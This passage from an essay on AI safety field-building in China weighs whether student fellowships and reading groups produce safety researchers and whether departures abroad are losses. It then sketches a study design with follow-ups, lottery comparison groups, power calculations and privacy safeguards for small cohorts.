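Some people in this debate think the whole purpose is to get a few people into influential positions. The 2018 guide for China specialists estimated that at most about a third of those who tried the path would succeed. By that standard, a programme could succeed even if two-thirds of its participants ended up doing something else. It also would not matter much if participants left China, since they could still be useful elsewhere. For example, 80,000 Hours thinks that understanding between Chinese and European specialists could also be significant, because Britain and the European Union may influence advanced AI through regulation or the laboratories they host.

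The history of AI safety in China partly supports this view. The Carnegie Endowment credits the senior Chinese figures who joined international meetings and statements with helping to make AI safety a legitimate policy concern, though one that ranked below economic growth. A small number of people evidently mattered a great deal, but they were already established in their field and did not owe their positions to student groups. Their example is a reason to approach professors rather than run a fellowship for undergraduates.

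AI Safety Hong Kong lists "talent leakage" among the main risks to its work, because the people it trains might take jobs abroad and leave the city without a local community. It also worries that the word "AI" will draw large audiences who never go on to work on safety. So far it reports a "decent conversion rate" but gives no figure, and the rate measures whether people become interested in safety, which is a much lower standard than a career in it.

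On the mainland, a departure can do more harm. The Arete Fellowship stopped when one person left, and each experienced member who goes abroad leaves one fewer person who could teach the next group. CMLKevin and Sun say that Chinese companies badly lack access to people with safety skills. A programme that sent all its best students to California would make that shortage worse.

Still, not every departure is a loss. Ng worked in Oxford before she worked in Beijing, and a survey taken during her fellowship would have counted her as working abroad. Many students at a Sino-foreign university are foreigners who always intended to go home. The Concordia visit also suggests that the two aims depend on each other. People at OpenAI wanted to know how seriously Chinese companies take the risks, and specialists abroad can tell them only if they keep in touch with those companies, which requires some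 people to stay in China.

Another weakness of the case for counting only a few successes is that it is very hard to prove wrong. Almost any programme can find one impressive graduate if it waits long enough, and that person may have been heading for the same career anyway. Supporters of this view should say in advance how many such people they expect, and by when.

### The data that would decide it

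A useful study would include everyone who attended the first meeting, even those who later dropped out. It would record what they already planned to do, then follow up after one, three and five years to record their job, their country, how much of their work concerned safety and whether they still worked with people in China. The organisers who regard departures as losses would have the better argument if most of those abroad had lost contact, but not if many had returned or regularly worked with Chinese colleagues.

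The study would also need a comparison group, because people who join these courses are already unusually interested. AI Safety Hong Kong gets more registrations for its reading group than it has places. If its planned fellowship also attracts more suitable applicants than it can take, the organisers could award places by lottery and later compare those who got in with those who didn't. The lottery wouldn't reduce the number of places, and the two groups should be similar at the start.

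The biggest difficulty is that cohorts are small. If one of twelve participants takes a job in AI safety, the observed rate is about 8 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 38 per cent. Even if a course raised the true rate from 5 to 10 per cent, which would be an excellent result, a study would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The course group alone would require 36 cohorts the size of the last one at NYU Shanghai, so organisers would have to pool their results over many years.

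It would be dangerous for organisers to keep a shared list of everyone who had joined a group. Each organiser could hold the names separately and share only totals, but in a group of twelve even a total can identify someone. Any classmate could work out who was meant by "one member began a doctorate in Britain". The organisers would have to combine totals from several groups before publishing anything.

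A cheaper approach would be to survey people who already work on AI safety in China, asking them anonymously how they first came across the subject and whether a course or group changed their plans. This would miss everyone who had left the field or the country, so it couldn't measure how many members a group had lost. But if almost nobody at the main research groups had attended a fellowship or reading group, it would be hard to argue that the student groups had supplied China's AI safety researchers.
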